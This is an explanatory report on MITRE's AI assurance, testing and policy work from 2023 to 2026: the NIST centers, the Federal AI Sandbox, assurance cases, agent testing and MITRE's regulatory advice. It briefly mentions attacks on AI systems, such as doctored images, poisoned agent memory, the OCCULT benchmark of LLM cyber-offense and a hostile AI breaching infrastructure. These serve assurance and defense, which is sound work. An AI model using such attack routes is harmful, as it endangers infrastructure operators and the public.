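In December 2025, NIST chose MITRE to run two AI centers, one for manufacturing productivity and one for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST, MITRE Partner on $20m AI Centers For Manufacturing and Cybersecurity* puts the total investment at $20 million. That is a modest sum for two national centers, enough to pay for about 110 people for one year at the rate implied by MITRE's Air Force contract.

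The manufacturing center aims to help American factories become more efficient and improve quality. MITRE (2025) says the cybersecurity center plans to use AI to detect threats in real time, automate responses and predict failures. NIST also expects the centers to develop ways of evaluating AI technology. Much of their work is therefore meant to get companies to use AI, and testing is a means to that end. In August 2026, MITRE's *Activating the National Vision for Science* (2026) still described the centers' plans and reported no results.

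### Defense work without public results

MITRE publishes some of its methods for testing military AI. Results from tests of particular military systems do not appear to be public, so outsiders can judge the methods but not how well they work. Secrecy is often justified, since a list of a targeting system's weaknesses would help an enemy. But it is in some tension with MITRE's 2024 memo, which urged the government to publish red-teaming and assurance reports "where appropriate".

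MITRE did some of this work for the Pentagon office that oversees testing during development. It wrote guidance called SEPTAR to help programs plan AI tests early, and the office looked for four or five programs to try it, according to Pomales (2025). The outcome of those trials is not public. *Measuring AIES Trustworthiness* (Pomales, 2025) describes a related method in which testers decide which tests a system needs by studying how developers built it.

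The most detailed method came from MITRE, the Pentagon's AI office and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adapts MITRE's process to military purchasing. The adapted process centers on an assurance case, a structured argument that evidence supports a claim about the system. The main claim is that the system will do its job, within set limits and throughout its life, without unacceptable risk.

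An assurance case is meant to keep specialists from missing dangers that fall between their fields. A security team might check a robot's software for familiar weaknesses while a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Each could approve the robot without asking whether a doctored image would make it move dangerously. Putting the evidence from both groups into one argument should make that gap easier to see.

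Kapusta and colleagues also hoped that clear requirements would get AI to troops faster. The framework is a proposal, and it lets developers choose their own methods for assessing risk, so a hurried program could still choose easy ones.

MITRE staff have also helped measure how AI could help attackers. OCCULT, whose creators include MITRE's Guido Zarrella, tests language models in simulated cyber operations. Older tests often used all-or-nothing hacking puzzles, which reveal little about the separate skills an attacker needs. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of AI benchmarks, reports that OCCULT's early results pointed to a significant advance in AI-enabled cyber threats.

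### The Federal AI Sandbox

Agencies that want to build or test a model may lack the computers they need. MITRE's Federal AI Sandbox, which opened in late 2024 in Ashburn, Virginia, gives them access to a supercomputer. The supercomputer still had 248 Nvidia H100 processors in April 2026, according to MITRE's *Supercharging Government Innovation* (2026). Leading AI companies train models on clusters hundreds of times larger, but 248 processors are plenty for adapting an existing model to an agency's data and testing the result.

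All of MITRE's federal sponsors can use the Sandbox, which may hold sensitive but unclassified data, according to MITRE (2026). An agency can submit a job, such as training a small model on its own records, and MITRE's engineers help prepare the data. Clancy called this "white glove service" in an interview for IT Brew's *MITRE pushes cyber-minded agencies to play in AI sandbox* (2024).

The best-documented users of the Sandbox are the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and its National Weather Service. They are working with MITRE on ocean forecasts at one-kilometer resolution, which could help ships and improve hurricane warnings, according to NVIDIA's *MITRE's Federal AI Sandbox Unleashes AI's Potential for Public Good*. NVIDIA sold MITRE the hardware, which is a reason to treat its praise with some caution. Other projects use AI to interpret complicated rules on public benefits,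 analyze images and help defend infrastructure from hackers. MITRE says the Sandbox can also be used for military command and control.

Manchenton reports in *Top Publication Honors Impact of MITRE's Federal AI Sandbox* that the project won an industry award for delivering value. The article lists first-year projects but doesn't say how much any forecast improved or how much faster anyone received benefits.

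### Assuring agents that change

MITRE's definition of AI assurance has barely changed since 2024, and its *AI Assurance* page still features the title of the paper that set out the four steps. MITRE has since added *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a framework for securing AI-enabled systems, and *The AI Assurance Landscape* (2025), which puts more weight on risks to the people and institutions around a system. MITRE has also changed how it promotes this work. In 2024, it justified its lab partly by citing federal orders that required agencies to manage AI risks. By August 2026, Peters was presenting independent testing as what makes large-scale adoption possible.

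AI agents are harder to test with this process, because most testing assumes that a system will behave in use as it did in the test, and that assumption is less reliable for agents. MITRE's lab was already offering sample agents for developers to build on in 2024, and its newer ATLAS entries give red teams many more ways to attack agents.

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. An agent takes many steps, so a small early error can alter everything that follows. It may choose new sources or tools after testing ends. If it keeps memories, its behavior can change even though nobody has updated it. Testers may therefore have good evidence about the agent they examined but still know too little about how it behaves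 in the field.

The study exposes a weak point in the Assurance Plan, though it isn't about MITRE. The plan's rules on changes work best when someone knows a change has occurred. An agent that has slowly filled its memory with bad information may never trigger them. Monitoring could catch the problem, and both MITRE's process and the military framework call for it.

Richard and colleagues recommend narrower promises, such as assuring an agent for a limited mission, along with strict limits on its actions and expiry dates for test evidence. These recommendations fit MITRE's view that AI can be assured only for a particular use. They also move much more of the work to after deployment, a stage that MITRE planned but did not carry out in its robot pilot.

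## What AI policies has MITRE recommended, and what came of them?

MITRE is not allowed to lobby, but it can publish policy papers and answer the government's public requests for advice. Since 2023 it has used both to argue that the government should regulate particular uses of AI through existing regulators, and should support testing and the sharing of information about attacks.

### 2023: regulate uses, not AI in general

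Charles Clancy, now MITRE's chief technology officer, was the lead author of its 2023 paper *A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security*. At the time, lawmakers were debating whether to license AI models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, had called for national AI agencies and limits on access to computing power. The paper opposed both ideas.

They argued that AI would soon be part of most technology, so a single AI agency would duplicate the work of every other regulator. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, already regulates software used as a medical device and could extend its rules to AI. It would need to hire more AI experts, but it already knows which medical errors are dangerous.

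They argued against limiting computing power because researchers were finding ways to do more with less of it, a worldwide limit might require military force to enforce, and a partial one would help America's rivals. The first reason is weak because the research they cited was on LoRA, a method that reduces the computing power needed to adapt an existing model, while the proposed limits were mainly about training new ones. The difficulty of enforcing a worldwide limit is a better objection.

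Clancy and his co-authors recommended different measures for different kinds of AI:

- **AI as a component of a larger system:** Developers should have to write an assurance case before deploying the system.
- **AI that extends what a person can do:** Systems should keep records that show who used them to cause harm, and penalties should rise with the harm. MITRE calls this system auditability.
- **AI that acts on its own:** The government should strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure, because a hostile AI would have to break in by the same routes as a human attacker.

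Auditability is most useful against someone who misuses a company's AI service. A criminal who runs a freely available model on a private computer can turn off the records. Clancy and his co-authors recognized part of this problem. They noted that some users could stay anonymous and that punishment comes after the harm, so they also wanted outside watchdogs to be able to monitor AI services in near real time.

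They opposed limits on research toward artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most tasks. They preferred funding research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend.

### 2024: nine recommendations for the next president

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI directed NIST to write guidelines for AI safety and security. MITRE (2024) advised NIST to model them on its Cybersecurity Framework, which organizations adapt to their own risks.

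In July 2024, four months before the presidential election, MITRE wrote a memo for the winner, *Assuring AI Security and Safety Through AI Regulation*. It kept the sector-by-sector approach but called for much more from the White House. It recommended that, within six months, the new president issue an executive order mandating auditability. Developers would have to disclose their training data and the foundation models (large general-purpose models) they built their systems on.

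MITRE also wanted the government to require MITRE's assurance process, including an AI Assurance Plan. Its other recommendations included an intelligence program to follow adversaries' use of AI and a National AI Center of Excellence to coordinate the work.

The memo also supported an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). An ISAC is a hub through which organizations in one sector, such as banking or water supply, warn each other about threats. MITRE wanted the AI version to cover accidents as well as attacks, including bias and models whose performance declines over time. That would have filled a gap in ATLAS, which largely leaves out failures not caused by an attacker.

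MITRE called the AI-ISAC "recently established", so it was supporting the center rather than proposing it. It is unclear which body MITRE meant, because the government was still planning its own AI-ISAC in 2026.

### 2025: the same tools, with adoption first

In January 2025, President Trump ordered his officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. The White House then asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. MITRE (2025) replied on March 13 with recommendations in four areas:

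- **Partnerships:** Create Federal Frontier Labs, where companies, universities and the government would work on problems with little commercial appeal.
- **Adoption:** Run pilot projects, simplify purchasing rules, give early adopters legal protection and promote AI assurance.
- **Security:** Protect data centers, chips and models, share information about attacks, and extend vetting similar to security clearances to staff at important AI companies.
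- **Workforce:** Train people to build AI and work with it.

Two months later, MITRE applied these ideas to the government's AI research plan. Clancy co-wrote *MITRE Response to 2025 National AI R&D Strategic Plan RFI* with Garris, Robbins and colleagues. The full response, dated May 29 (MITRE, 2025), proposed "grand challenges" in seven areas, from biotechnology to the running of government. The Federal Frontier Labs would train specialized models on government data that private companies can't normally use. MITRE also asked for a network of assurance labs, one for each sector, and for research funding to support ISACs and the wider use of ATLAS.

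Much of this advice would have been familiar to the Biden administration, but its purpose had changed:

| Subject | 2023–2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who should regulate | Existing sector regulators | Existing sector regulators |
| Main reason for assurance | Safety and public trust | Faster adoption, supported by trust |
| Auditability | An executive order should require it | The government should promote standards and practices |
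| Overall approach to rules | A "comprehensive" framework | "Minimal, targeted rules" |
| New national institution | National AI Center of Excellence | Federal Frontier Labs |

Some of the change was in emphasis. Clancy and his co-authors were already worried about competition with China in 2023, and MITRE never stopped recommending assurance. MITRE also dropped some themes. In an earlier filing on the same research plan, it had presented its advice as a way to advance "technology, equity, and scientific integrity", but the May 2025 response doesn't mention equity.

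The retreat on auditability matters more because a legal duty to disclose training data is very different from a voluntary standard. MITRE didn't explain why the duty it had recommended eight months earlier was no longer needed. A demand for new mandates would probably have failed in March 2025, so MITRE had a practical reason not to repeat the recommendation. But readers can't tell whether it had changed its mind or was recommending what it thought the new administration would accept.

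### Peters's views and the 2026 filings

Mark Peters has kept to the 2025 approach. He argues that independent testing makes large-scale adoption possible. This is plausible for a cautious agency, which may refuse to use a system until someone has tested it. It is less obvious for an agency in a hurry, since a thorough test may show that the agency should wait or drop the system.

In its August 2026 newsletter, MITRE agreed with a White House science report that many important problems are too large for an academic lab, span too many disciplines for one department and are too hard for a company to commercialize. MITRE concluded that research should be connected to national priorities and that agencies and disciplines should work together more closely. This argument also supports MITRE's own model, since FFRDCs exist to do this kind of work.

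MITRE may not have responded to one of the main AI security consultations of 2026. NIST asked how to secure AI agents and received more than 80 substantive replies in March. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) lists many of the replies, and none is from MITRE, though the list is incomplete and could have left out a reply from MITRE.

Several organizations still cited MITRE's ATLAS in their replies, and Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network proposed extending it. The most common position was that NIST should add to its existing frameworks instead of building a new one, which is close to MITRE's 2024 advice. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, NIST's review (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), found that respondents also wanted the government to help with information sharing.

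### The slow progress of the AI-ISAC

The AI-ISAC is the clearest match between MITRE's advice and government policy. In July 2025, the AI Action Plan told the Department of Homeland Security to set it up with the Commerce Department's AI center and the White House's cyber office. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. MITRE had wanted it to cover accidents as well as attacks, but the plan described its purpose more narrowly, as sharing "AI-security threat information and intelligence".

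Seven months later, the center was still "a pre-decisional memo", Nick Andersen of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told reporters, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He knew of no completion date and said officials wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. CISA was also poorly equipped to lead the work. An unnamed source in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) said in May that it lacked resources and leadership.

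The White House then set up other bodies. In June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the clearinghouse's job is to coordinate a voluntary program to scan for software vulnerabilities, confirm them and distribute patches. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that by mid-July the administration had brought together AI developers and providers of essential services for this purpose.

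The clearinghouse has a different purpose from the AI-ISAC that MITRE supported. If an advanced model finds a flaw in a hospital's software, the clearinghouse can help get it fixed. But hospitals still need a way to learn when another hospital's AI starts to misread scans or is tricked by an attacker into releasing patient records.

In October, Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible role in it. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reported that in mid-November a federal AI task force was still discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. No one seems to have announced that the AI-ISAC has opened. MITRE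 (2024) had started its own AI incident-sharing service in October 2024, nine months before the Action Plan.

### Other recommendations, and whether MITRE made a difference

MITRE advised against creating a single AI regulator. The United States still has none, but it had none before that advice either. The administration now pays more attention to what the most advanced models can do, whichever industry uses them, an approach the 2023 paper didn't favor. The change is a reasonable response to models that find software flaws at scale, because the same model could help an attacker against a bank, a hospital and a power company on the same day, and no sector regulator could deal with that alone.

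MITRE wanted an order on AI auditability within six months of the inauguration, but none appears to have been issued. There has been some progress toward the network of assurance labs it recommended, if one counts the UMass lab and the two centers MITRE runs for NIST. But those centers exist mainly to promote AI adoption, and they fall far short of a lab for every sector.

Even for the AI-ISAC, it is hard to show that MITRE caused the government to act. MITRE backed the idea a year before the Action Plan, but ISACs already served finance, water and health care, so an AI version was an obvious next step. MITRE's response on the Action Plan called for information sharing, but its passage on the subject didn't mention a new center. Many others could also influence the plan. Just Security names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several research groups among those that responded.

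The lack of a credit to MITRE doesn't show whether the plan drew on MITRE's response, because the response allowed the government to reuse its contents without attribution. MITRE probably helped make the idea of an AI-ISAC familiar to officials. Better evidence would be a draft of the plan that borrowed MITRE's wording, or an official's account of why the plan included the AI-ISAC.

### Does MITRE recommend what it sells?

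Much of MITRE's advice would create demand for its own work. The 2024 memo asked the government to require MITRE's assurance process and to build labs "modeled after MITRE's AI Assurance and Discovery Lab". The May 2025 response asked for money to develop ATLAS and suggested that FFRDCs could act as catalysts for the grand challenges. Peters defended independent testing and, in the same sentence, called it a key MITRE capability.

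MITRE's June 2024 summit on AI assurance raises a similar concern. More than 150 people attended. Robbins and colleagues report that government panelists wanted a nationwide network of assurance labs in which FFRDCs would play "a critical role", and that one speaker called ATLAS "the platform" on which to model incident reporting. It counts in MITRE's favor that these were officials' opinions. But MITRE hosted the event, invited the agencies, kept the press out and published the summary without naming the speakers, so outsiders can't check how widely the officials shared these views.

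MITRE replies that it has no owners or shareholders, sells no products and doesn't compete with industry, and that its advice is therefore free from political and commercial pressure. This is a good answer to the charge of profiteering, because nobody at MITRE gets a dividend when an agency orders more tests. MITRE also publishes ATLAS and its assurance process for anyone to use. It has encouraged other organizations to copy its lab, which a company protecting its market would be unlikely to do.

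But a nonprofit can still want to grow, or at least to avoid layoffs. MITRE depends on government contracts, and it had just lost several of them when it wrote its May 2025 response. An organization in that position seems unlikely to be free from political pressure. Another, less cynical explanation for its advice is that people who have spent years testing AI tend to believe in testing. That belief may be correct, and an adviser with no stake in testing would probably know less about it.

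Wallsten and Lam raise a related concern about the companies that advised NIST on AI agents. Whichever design NIST adopts becomes the one others must build around, and even a voluntary standard can become hard to avoid once courts, insurers and government buyers rely on it. Although they didn't apply this argument to MITRE, it fits a proposal to require AI Assurance Plans across the government, because MITRE would know the required method better than anyone else.

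The ban on competing with industry does not solve this problem, because sponsors still rarely check whether someone else could do MITRE's work better. An agency that follows MITRE's advice to test its AI could avoid the problem by asking another organization to decide how much testing it needs.
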